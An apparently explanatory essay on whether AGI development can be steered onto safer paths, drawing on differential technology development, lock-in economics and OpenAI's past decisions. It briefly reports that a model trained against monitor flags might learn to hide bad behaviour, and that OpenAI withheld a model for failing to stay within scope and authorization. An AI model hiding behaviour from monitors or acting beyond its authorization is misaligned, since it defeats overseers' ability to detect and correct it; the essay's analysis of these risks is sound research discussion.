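# Whether AGI development can be steered onto safer paths at identifiable decision points

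## What it would mean to steer AGI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies are trying to build it, and some of the people working on it warn that it could do severe harm. Steering AGI development means choosing a less risky way to build such a system from several options, and then keeping to it. This is less demanding than halting AGI development, but more demanding than adding safeguards to whatever the companies build.

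### What AGI means

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "AGI" in 1997, but almost nobody noticed, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The term resurfaced around 2002, when Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested it as a book title for a group of researchers who wanted a name for machines with general ability.

Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted by Caporal in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Software that did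 most paid work somewhat better than the average employee would meet OpenAI's definition but fall well short of the 99th percentile. Huxiu lists two more definitions, one from the researcher François Chollet based on how efficiently a system learns and one from Anthropic based on how much it speeds up research.

Part of the trouble is that people use "AGI" to refer to two different properties. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* separates generality from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares about generality, told Musser that AGI arrived with those early models. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term, thinks current systems still don't qualify, because a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the whole internet first.

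A rule that takes effect "when AGI arrives" has no agreed starting date. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once contained such a rule, and Huxiu reports that a fixed term has replaced it. Measurements of AI capability also vary. On one set of problems, the score of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, changed by 37 percentage points depending on the interface between the model and the test. A workable decision point therefore has to depend on something easier to observe, such as the start of a training run.

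### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its developers begin by choosing an architecture, the design of the neural network. This includes how many layers the network has, how information passes between them, and whether the model works through a problem by writing text or inside its own numerical states. The parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training, fit only one architecture, so a company that later wants a different architecture usually has to train again.

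In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. Musser explains that doing this well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* lists the data sources as public internet material, information from partners, and whatever users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The developer can decide at this stage what data to leave out. Removing a dangerous ability from a finished model is harder, and Shah and colleagues call it technically elusive so far.

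The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when the outcome is good, making it more likely to repeat what it did. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* describes how OpenAI's models learn in this way to write a long chain of thought before they answer, test different approaches and catch their own mistakes. The choice of what to reward has lasting consequences. For instance, a developer could penalise the model each time monitoring software flags bad behaviour. Shah and colleagues are wary of this because the model might learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it.

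A company's own staff use a model before outsiders get it, often to write software and do research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's newest models, covers this internal deployment separately. The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the controls on internal use resemble those on outside customers. At this stage, the company can decide what work the model may do, including whether it may help build its successor.

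The last stage is release, when a developer can offer the model to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, or publish its parameters as an open-weight model that anyone can run and modify. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization." Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that the company paused training of its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off their internet access.

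### Paths and decision points

A path is a way of reaching AGI, defined by the kind of system, how its makers train it, how fast they go, and who controls the result. For example, a company follows one path if it builds a system that answers questions but cannot act by itself, improves it slowly, and keeps the parameters on its own machines.

A decision point is a moment when an identifiable actor can choose between paths and would have to give up more to switch later. For example, a head of research who prefers another architecture only has to change a plan in the week before pretraining starts, but three months later would have to discard the training run. A technology has reached lock-in when switching would mean giving up so much that nobody will do it, even for a better path.

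By these definitions, OpenAI's decisions in the autumn of 2026 were a real but modest form of steering. They changed the pace and one condition of training, and within two months the company was selling a newer model from the same line.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known source for the idea of steering is a short passage in *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom surveys the ways humanity might destroy itself and asks what policy could do about the technological ones. He assumes that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, preventing it is probably impossible. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots could destroy humanity. He argues that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. The policy he proposes, differential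 technological development, is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up useful ones, above all those that protect people against other technologies. Under this policy, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons, and defences against nanobots should come before many powers can build the nanobots.

Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against the other threats. He allowed one main exception. If it matters that superintelligence comes from uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) rather than from artificial intelligence, then nanotechnology should perhaps come first, because it would make uploading much easier. This exception is the part of his argument closest to steering AGI,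 because it treats the choice between two routes to superintelligence as a matter of safety.

Anders Sandberg, Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, later worked out the idea in more detail in *Differential Technology Development*. He describes several kinds of protective technology. Some modify the dangerous technology itself, as locks on nuclear weapons do. Others defend against it from outside or replace it, as clean energy replaces fossil fuels. Sandberg observes that safety features engineers add late often end up useless. The United States introduced its nuclear weapon locks in the 1960s, for example, but the armed forces resented them, and the codes may have been all zeros for years.

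He also finds an asymmetry between slowing technologies and speeding them up. To keep a dangerous technology out of the world, everyone able to build it must abstain. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 5%, that chance is 23% for five developers and 64% for twenty. Sandberg and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse, and it can occur even when every developer means well. A protective technology needs only one willing funder, so having more potential funders makes it more likely to be developed. Steering AGI involves both kinds of task. A single laboratory can invent a better way to monitor AI systems, but all laboratories must hold back to keep the world off a riskier path.

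Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts both halves of Bostrom's passage. He thinks it is too dismissive of imperfect bans, which can be worth having just as a house lock is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He suggests that public opposition has plausibly stopped or delayed some kinds of nuclear technology without a ban, by making them expensive to develop. His deeper worry is whether technologies can be sorted into dangerous and protective at all. Many analysts argued that a missile shield, which looks defensive, would make a nuclear first strike more tempting to the country it protects. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, and others that they are obviously dangerous. He suspects that few people today would classify superintelligence as Bostrom did in 2002. Nielsen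 offers these as rough notes and grants that some cases, such as aircraft safety engineering, are clear. But AGI is not one of the clear cases, and his objection also applies to the choice between paths.

### Five conditions

Put together, this literature implies that steering works only if all of the following hold:

1. The paths diverge, and stay apart.
2. People can recognise the safer one.
3. Someone notices the decision point in time.
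4. Someone has the authority to choose.
5. The choice survives competition.

The strongest challenge to divergence is what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture, which holds that unless research effectively stops, humanity will sooner or later obtain every important capability that technology can provide. If that is right, people will eventually try every path to AGI, and choosing between them only determines which comes first. Sandberg takes the conjecture seriously but still thinks that order matters a great deal. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, for example, the New World would have escaped its great epidemics. So the paths only need to stay apart long enough for protection to be in place when somebody takes the riskier one.

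Sandberg is less pessimistic than Nielsen about recognition. He expects foresight to work best when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, when progress comes in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly. AI meets some of these conditions. Shah and colleagues' approach depends on the assumption that abilities will not jump suddenly as computing power and research effort grow, which would let developers test each step before the next. They add that the steps may come very fast in calendar time if AI systems take over AI research.

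Speed also makes decision points harder to notice. Sandberg cites the Collingridge dilemma, from David Collingridge's work on the social control of technology, which says that the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. Shah and colleagues face the same problem inside a laboratory, where they must prepare safeguards before there is clear evidence of the abilities that would require them.

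On authority, Bostrom wrote that "we" can affect the order in which technologies are developed, but that the extent depends on who "we" are. According to Sandberg's survey of past bans, bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, and when there is a single point of decision. Frontier AI meets the first condition because it needs huge data centres, but demand is immense and each company decides for itself.

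Competition can make a safer path hard to keep to, because such a path often carries a safety tax, an extra cost or delay that rivals can avoid. Shah and colleagues, who work for one of the competitors, warn of a race to the bottom on safety unless the industry agrees on standards.

Steering can fail even when four of the five conditions are met, as a hypothetical case shows. A company called Halden must choose a design for its next model. One design reasons in English. The other reasons in numbers that nobody can interpret, and costs a third less to run. The two need different software and training methods, so switching later would be slow. Halden's researchers know the readable design is safer and say so before training begins, and the chief executive, who has the power to decide, chooses it. Nine months later a rival releases a model with the unreadable design at two thirds of Halden's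 price. Customers leave, and Halden's board orders a switch. Halden would also end up with the unreadable design if it had no rival but its researchers raised the matter a month after training ended. The chief executive would then keep that design because switching would mean writing off the whole training run.

If each of the five conditions had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But they are not really independent, and meeting one can make another more likely. For example, an authority with power over several companies at once would also weaken the competition between them.

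### AI systems in late 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, as the company's new frontier model. It is the first model OpenAI has released to outsiders that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Geekweek explains this threshold as a real ability to speed up research on the next generation, still under human supervision. Three days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 problem about prime numbers. Eisenstadt and Metz, in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*, report that a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology verified the work on his own computer and had seen at least three other verifications. The $1 million prize requires publication in a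 peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*. The American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the leading models, and users quoted in thezvi's *AI #196* rate Google's new Gemini Neon above its rivals on some hard problems. China is the main challenger. Huxiu describes its models as catching up fast, and Elbadil's news roundup *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026) credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with the best performance for the price among open-weight models.

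## Whether technological paths can be chosen

AGI development can be steered only if it has more than one possible path, and some people in the AI industry doubt that it does. In 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy, published an essay called "The future of AI is already written." They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives determine which technologies appear and in what order. If they are right, a company that refuses to build autonomous agents can affect only when such agents arrive and who builds them.

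### The case for a fixed order

Fortune reported that the three founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, had worked at the research institute Epoch AI. Their essay uses the idea of a "tech tree", from the computer game Civilization, in which each discovery unlocks later ones. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* repeats the story that the game's designer, Sid Meier, threw the tree together after cursory research and meant to make a proper one later. The Mechanize founders think a real tech tree exists, and that people discover it rather than design it.

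Mechanize's main evidence is that separate inventors often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on 14 February 1876, and *Two Paths to the Telephone* (Hounshell, 1980) treats this as a model case of simultaneous invention. The blog (Roughly) Daily cites a 1922 paper with 150 such cases and a 1961 count of 261. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) had already reached the same conclusion as Mechanize, that if such cases are common, a rerun of history would produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

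The founders add that civilisations with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for over 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a standing army. For a modern example, the essay uses large language models. The founders estimate from the chipmaker Nvidia's sales that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

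The founders also argue that societies could easily hold back nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job for nearly the same price. They consider nuclear weapons a better test of whether a technology can be held back, since nothing else does what the weapons do, and several countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. The founders put AI in the same class as the weapons, arguing that a machine can in principle do any task, so a country that declines to use AI will fall behind, and systems that replace workers will eventually beat systems that assist them.

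Mechanize has a financial stake in this question. The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents* describes the company's business as making simulated workplaces where AI companies train agents. That stake is a reason to check Mechanize's argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries show that an invention rarely depends on one person once its ingredients exist, so a laboratory is unlikely to prevent one merely by abstaining. The lists leave out inventions that nobody made, so they can't show that every possible technology gets built. They also don't rule out a choice between designs. Gray's telephone receiver used a vibrating diaphragm and Bell's used a metal reed, and a long legal fight settled who would control the business. If a path includes the kind of system and who controls it, the telephone had more than one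 path in 1876.

### What the critics dispute and what they concede

*Technocalvinism*, published by Luke Drago in October 2025, gives the fullest reply. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI models for individual users, so he has a commercial interest on the other side of the debate. He begins with societies that had the ingredients for a technology but did without it. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built paved roads, one more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of draught animals, but Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows and that the Incas had llamas. He also mentions Roman concrete, whose recipe Europe lost for nearly two thousand years.

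Mechanize could reply that Mexico has plenty of wheels today. Drago anticipates this reply and calls it unfalsifiable, because a prediction with no time limit can never fail. He makes a similar complaint about the nuclear comparison. Mechanize starts with a claim about technology in general, then narrows it to technologies that give a decisive advantage, so it can dismiss any technology people gave up as not decisive. The complaint is fair to the essay as written. The narrower claim can still be tested if somebody judges how large an advantage a technology offers before seeing whether people gave that technology up.

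His argument about recruitment is weaker. He says that if full automation were inevitable, Mechanize would not need to persuade anyone to work on it. But the founders claim only that people cannot change the outcome. They say people can bring it about sooner, which is reason enough to hire.

Two other critics accept much more of the determinist case. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller calls himself a technodeterminist. He responds to the essay's image of humanity as a stream running down to a valley floor by pointing out that much of the world's water sits in lakes and glaciers, and that some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. He adds that the route matters even when the end is certain. Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada left slowly and peacefully, while the end of British rule in India displaced millions and killed hundreds of thousands.

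The LessWrong essay *Human Agency at Stake*, by senyakk, responds to a colleague who thinks a few people at critical moments can send technology down different branches. Senyakk agrees with Mechanize that automation will come whatever anyone does, but thinks it is still undecided who will own it and who will benefit. Senyakk grants that the delays can be long and depend on circumstance. Cornelius Drebbel built a navigable submarine in 1620, but almost two centuries passed before anyone used such a vessel in combat.

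Even Mechanize allows that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible," so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Steering is still possible if the destination is fixed, because it only requires the riskier path to come later. How hard it is to change paths once people have started down one matters more.

### How lock-in happens

The standard account comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, whose paper *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) studies technologies that improve as more people adopt them. For instance, engineers learn from a technology's use, and a railway is more useful when neighbouring railways share its track gauge, as the survey *Path Dependence* explains.

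In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them prefer A by taste and half prefer B, in random order. Each also values a technology more for every earlier adopter. With simple numbers, the values are:

| Newcomer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |
| Prefers B | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adopters of B |

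At first everyone follows their own taste. Suppose 60 people have chosen A and 39 have chosen B, and the next person prefers B. She would get 8 + 6 = 14 from A and 10 + 3.9 = 13.9 from B, so she picks A. Anyone who prefers B will pick A when 8 + 0.1a > 10 + 0.1b, where a and b are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, which simplifies to a − b > 20. Once A leads by more than 20, everyone picks A, and each choice increases the lead.

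Until then, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. The mathematical note *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes the two limits as absorbing barriers, or points of no return, one of which the lead will eventually reach. From an even start, each technology wins half the time, so people's tastes alone could not have predicted the winner. On average, 441 people choose before the contest is over. If A is already 10 ahead, its chance of winning is 31/42, or about 74%. The 441 and 74% figures assume that someone who finds the two technologies equally good follows their own taste.

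The worse technology can also win. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the paper, considers the case where everyone has the same taste but the technologies improve at different rates. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and each adoption raises the value of A by 0.1 or B by 0.3. The first person picks A, and so does everyone after. After 100 people have adopted A, it is worth 20, whereas B would have been worth 38 with as many adopters.

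A government that wanted B could pay people to choose it. At the start the gap is 2, and paying seven adopters, at a total cost of about 8, is enough for B to win without further help. If the government waits until 100 people have adopted A, the gap is 12 and it must pay 41 people, at a total cost of about 246, roughly thirty times as much. This is why it matters to notice a decision point early. Arthur adds that a government trying to keep both technologies in use must set the subsidy within a very narrow range, since a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the leader.

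Drago's favourite example, renewable energy, fits this model well. Governments subsidised it while it was uncompetitive, and production at scale made it cheap. He hopes for something similar with AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. He sees a deadline, because workers are the natural customers for such tools and the market shrinks if they lose their wages to automation first. But part of his case rested on how badly AI agents worked in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since.

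Even in theory, lock-in does not always happen. Arthur notes that rivals can share the market if a technology stops improving with use. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the good dam sites, and no single way of generating electricity has taken over.

### The light-water reactor

Robin Cowan applied this theory to nuclear power in a 1990 study of how the light-water reactor came to dominate. Light-water reactors use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas and graphite, or heavy water. Gas-cooled reactors looked likely to win in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

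Cowan attributes the reversal to the United States Navy, which adopted light water early for submarines and spent heavily on developing it. Light water therefore had a long head start when a market for civilian power stations appeared, and it was entrenched by the time other designs were ready to compete. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* adds in its abstract that the commitment to light water, which it calls not inherently safe, kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

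The Navy chose a reactor for its compactness, which is valuable in a submarine, and not because it was the safest way to supply cities with electricity. That choice still did much to determine which reactors civilian power plants used. Civilian reactor design was easiest to influence before most of the eventual buyers had entered the market. A developer choosing an AI design for one product could similarly influence which designs the rest of the industry uses.

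But the claim that light water reactors are the inferior design is hard to verify. The alternatives never had as much money or operating experience, so we can only compare a mature technology with a guess about how the others would have matured. The same difficulty applies to any claim that a better technological path was missed.

### Is harmful lock-in rare?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have pressed this difficulty hardest. They began with the QWERTY keyboard, the usual example of a bad standard that nobody can escape. In "The Fable of the Keys" (1990), they found that much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak keyboard came from a poorly controlled wartime Navy study in which August Dvorak seems to have been involved. A government test in the 1950s found no benefit from retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard.

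In a 1995 paper, Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence. In the first, early events decide the outcome, but it is no worse than the alternatives. In the second, people later regret the outcome, though they chose sensibly with what they knew. In the third, people knew of a better option that was worth switching to at the time, and still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the third kind is rare, because somebody can usually profit from fixing the mistake. For example, the owner of a better technology can sell it cheaply to early users and recover the money later. Arthur's model leaves this out, since nobody in it owns a technology or sets its price.

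This is a good objection to careless talk of lock-in, and AI companies do own their models and cut prices to win users. But it holds only if customers pay for the quality that makes a technology better. If a safer AI system mainly protects people who are not its customers, its developer cannot recover the cost of making it safer by selling to the people it protects. A market that readily replaces slow keyboards could therefore still get stuck with dangerous AI designs. The objection also makes it more important to know early which path is safer. If nobody can tell until later, a bad outcome is bad luck that no policy at the decision point would have prevented.

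### When competition removes choice

Arthur's adopters get stuck because of other adopters' choices. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, examined a different pressure in "On Technological Determinism" (2015). Many scholars of technology reject determinism because close studies of particular inventions repeatedly reveal choices, disputes and accidents. Dafoe thinks these scholars are right about the cases they study, but that determinists can still be right about many societies over long periods.

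Dafoe calls his mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Each state or firm may choose its technologies freely, but those that choose badly lose wars or customers, while the rest survive or are imitated by others. Over time, the technologies that remain in use are the ones that help their users compete, whether or not anyone wanted that result. He treats this as a special case of selection in general, so other values can shape what people build where military and economic competition is weak.

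Japan is a common example of a country choosing to limit a technology. Its rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century, after a long civil war, when the country was united and largely closed to foreigners. Historians dispute how completely guns disappeared, but Japan fell behind in weapons and did not suffer for it until American warships arrived in 1853. It then rearmed within a few decades.

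Selection works faster when the advantage is larger. If one economy grows at 3% a year and another at 2%, the first needs about 71 years to double its size relative to the second. If the first grows at 10% instead, it needs about nine years. A government could live with the smaller gap for a generation while it built up protection, but hardly with the larger one. So Mechanize's prediction that abstaining countries will quickly fall behind depends on how much growth AI adds and how much of that growth the safer path gives up.

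### Technologies that people held back

Human reproductive cloning looks like the clearest example of successful restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a team in China announced cloned monkeys in 2018, so biology doesn't seem to rule out cloning a person. Many countries ban it, and nobody has produced a verified human clone.

Dafoe's account explains this easily. A country with clones gains no advantage over its rivals, since a cloned child takes as long to grow up as any other. Infertile couples have other treatments, so demand is small. The risks fall on the patient and the baby, where a doctor can see them. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts. Medicine also had licensing bodies that could end a doctor's career.

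Biological weapons are a harder case because states do compete with weapons. President Nixon renounced them for the United States in 1969. The country gave up little, because it had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies. A treaty banning biological weapons opened for signature in 1972, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme. The treaty had no inspections, so each side had to rely on the other's word.

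Even Mechanize's example of nuclear weapons is less one-sided than the essay implies. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many more have the engineers and the money. Treaties, alliances and control of nuclear material probably limited which countries got the bomb, although they did not prevent its development.

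AI lacks most of what made cloning easy to restrain. Demand is enormous, the benefits come quickly, and much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company that decides whether to build it. No professional body licenses the people who train models. However, AI does require large, visible equipment, as nuclear weapons do.

These cases count against a plan to do without advanced AI altogether, but less against a plan to build it differently. Mechanize's founders accept that people can constrain a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. A safer AGI design would be such a substitute if its safety tax were small, so people could choose it under the founders' own rule.

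## The choices that led to today's AI systems

The history of the nuclear reactor suggests that one early buyer can set the design for a whole industry. To find out whether AI has had similar decision points, we would have to know what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. We can't observe that, but companies' announcements record what they chose and why, and their rivals' progress gives some idea of what would have happened anyway.

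### Working backwards from the chatbots

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) of Salford Business School look for the choices that produced today's leading AI products. They start with a successful product, such as the general-purpose chatbot, and work backwards through what it depended on to build a chain in which each step made the next possible. They give more weight to more influential steps, and mark where the chain forked and where a branch died out. Their analysis covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft, and includes investors, cloud-computing contracts and job moves as well as inventions. Their map of careers connects about 60 people to about 40 organisations, with OpenAI at the centre.

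They conclude that some of the most consequential choices were management decisions about openness, ownership and release. OpenAI sold access to its model GPT-3 instead of publishing it, for example, and the AI laboratories tied themselves to the big cloud companies. The study also names alternatives that companies gave up:

- OpenAI could have built an open research consortium around GPT-3. Fletcher and Khan consider this the most consequential path not taken.
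- OpenAI could have protected its Superalignment team, which it set up in 2023 for four years of research on keeping highly capable AI systems under control. It dissolved the team within a year.
- Google had a working chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 and could have released it for research while developing rules for its use.
- Anthropic could have turned Constitutional AI, a method in which a model revises its answers against written principles, into a standard for the industry.

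According to the study, alternatives succeeded when they fitted a commercial opportunity. They stalled when they needed coordination by public bodies or years of protection from commercial pressure. Others failed or were absorbed into larger products because rivals could copy their distinctive features. Anthropic is a mixed case. Its founders left OpenAI over safety and built a successful company, but it then took commitments of up to $8 billion from Amazon, whose main interest is selling cloud computing. If this pattern is real, a safer path to AGI is most likely to last when somebody can make money from it.

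The study is an interpretive preprint, and the researchers label many of its claims as hypotheses. They also write with hindsight. Anyone who works backwards from a successful product will find earlier steps that led to it, even if the product would have appeared without them. Fletcher and Khan do not estimate how much difference any step made, and some of their counterfactuals are loose. For example, they suggest that Anthropic would probably not exist if Google had released LaMDA in mid-2021, but by their own dates Anthropic was founded in February of that year. A rough way to check whether any of these choices mattered is to ask whether another company would have done the same within a year or two.

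### OpenAI's for-profit arm

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 its leaders created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take money from investors. OpenAI (2019) explained that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need billions of dollars to keep up. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they invested, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

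OpenAI could instead have remained a pure nonprofit with less computing power. People recognized immediately that this was a decision point. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy lead, told TechCrunch that discussions with everyone involved had gone on for more than a year. Irpan drafted *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (2020) the day after the announcement but did not publish it then because "lots of people were yelling." Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) contrasted the deal with OpenAI's founding purpose.

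OpenAI offered its first product fifteen months after its 2019 announcement, where it said it would concentrate on new technology, not commercial products. It had hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI.

DeepMind, which also aimed to build AGI, had already made a similar choice when it joined Google in 2014, so large corporations would have paid for AGI research whatever OpenAI did. The effect of OpenAI's decision on timing is less clear. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, estimates that the computing for GPT-3 cost about $49 million including trial runs, with a 90% range of $15 million to $130 million. OpenAI's founding donors had announced $1 billion, so a nonprofit might have managed GPT-3 if they had paid in full, but it would have struggled to afford the much larger models that followed.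 Without the 2019 decision, there would probably have been a leading AGI developer with no investors, though perhaps only for a few years. OpenAI has since changed its legal form again, according to its *Our structure* page.

### Paid access to GPT-3

OpenAI had already experimented with holding back a model. In February 2019 it published only a small version of GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, because it feared that people would use the full version for phishing or fake news. Critics objected to the restriction, and the article *OpenAI* in The Gradient publicly urged the company to release the full model. OpenAI did so after seeing no significant misuse over the following months.

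OpenAI treated the much more capable GPT-3 differently. From June 2020, it let approved customers send text to the model on its computers and receive replies, but did not give them the model's parameters. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing this interface over open publication: sales would help pay for research, few outsiders could have run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the interface but could not take back a published model. OpenAI (2024) later said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models, which would have been impossible if the hackers had run the models on their own machines.

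Fletcher and Khan put more weight on commercial incentives. Once OpenAI sold access, the model became an asset to protect, and customers who had built software on it could not easily switch. Control over access was also commercially valuable. Rethink Priorities estimated in 2022 that generating 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's interface, but $240 in computing for someone running BLOOM, a similar model that anyone could download.

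Almost any company in OpenAI's position would probably have kept GPT-3 closed. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. Rethink Priorities counted nine models of this kind before May 2022, and none of their developers made the parameters widely available.

Publishing GPT-3 would have been an unusual choice, and it would have made a large difference because open models at that level would have arrived about two years sooner. Meta released a comparable model, OPT-175B, to approved researchers in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI opened the GPT-3 interface, and BLOOM followed within months. Withholding GPT-3 could delay open models only until another capable developer released one, and doing so was getting cheaper. The final training run for OPT-175B cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of the estimate for GPT-3.

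In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published two open-weight models later that year, but it still sells access to its flagship models without publishing their weights.

### The release of ChatGPT

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web for anyone to use. OpenAI (2022) described it as a free "research preview" for learning about the model's strengths and weaknesses from users. OpenAI had already finished training the underlying GPT-3.5 model early that year. Staff then trained it further on conversations in which people played both the user and the assistant, and on people's rankings of its answers. OpenAI could have continued to serve only software developers, or waited for its next model.

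Hardly anyone at OpenAI thought the launch of ChatGPT was important. A press account quoted by Willison (2023) describes a betting pool on how many people would try it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million had signed up within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December. They rushed out a rival, Bard, in February, and a factual error in its promotional video cut the parent company's market value by about $100 billion in a day. In April, Google merged its two AI laboratories. Fletcher and Khan say these decisions would have counted as mistakes within Google's own research culture.

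A public chatbot would almost certainly have arrived soon without OpenAI. Google had LaMDA, and Character.AI, a start-up co-founded by one of LaMDA's engineers, had opened its chatbots to the public two months before ChatGPT's release. Anthropic had trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022. Anthropic said in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it began deploying Claude after the gap between its model and the best public ones narrowed.

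Google and Anthropic chose to delay releasing their chatbots, Google because it worried about safety and its reputation. If OpenAI had also waited, the first popular chatbot might have come from a small start-up, and Google might have had more time to prepare a response. A delay of a year or two could therefore have mattered for safety even if such a chatbot was inevitable.

The effect of ChatGPT's launch on progress towards AGI is less clear. Fletcher and Khan think it may have slowed progress, because a product with 100 million users attracts regulators and lawsuits and takes up researchers' time. Earlier evidence on GPT-3 suggests the opposite. Rethink Priorities found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do was the biggest factor speeding up similar models elsewhere, and ChatGPT attracted far more publicity. Microsoft's investment of a further $10 billion in January 2023 also makes it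 more likely that the launch sped up progress, at least in the short run.

### The request for a six-month pause

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories included the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Elon Musk. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

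No leading developer paused. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time.

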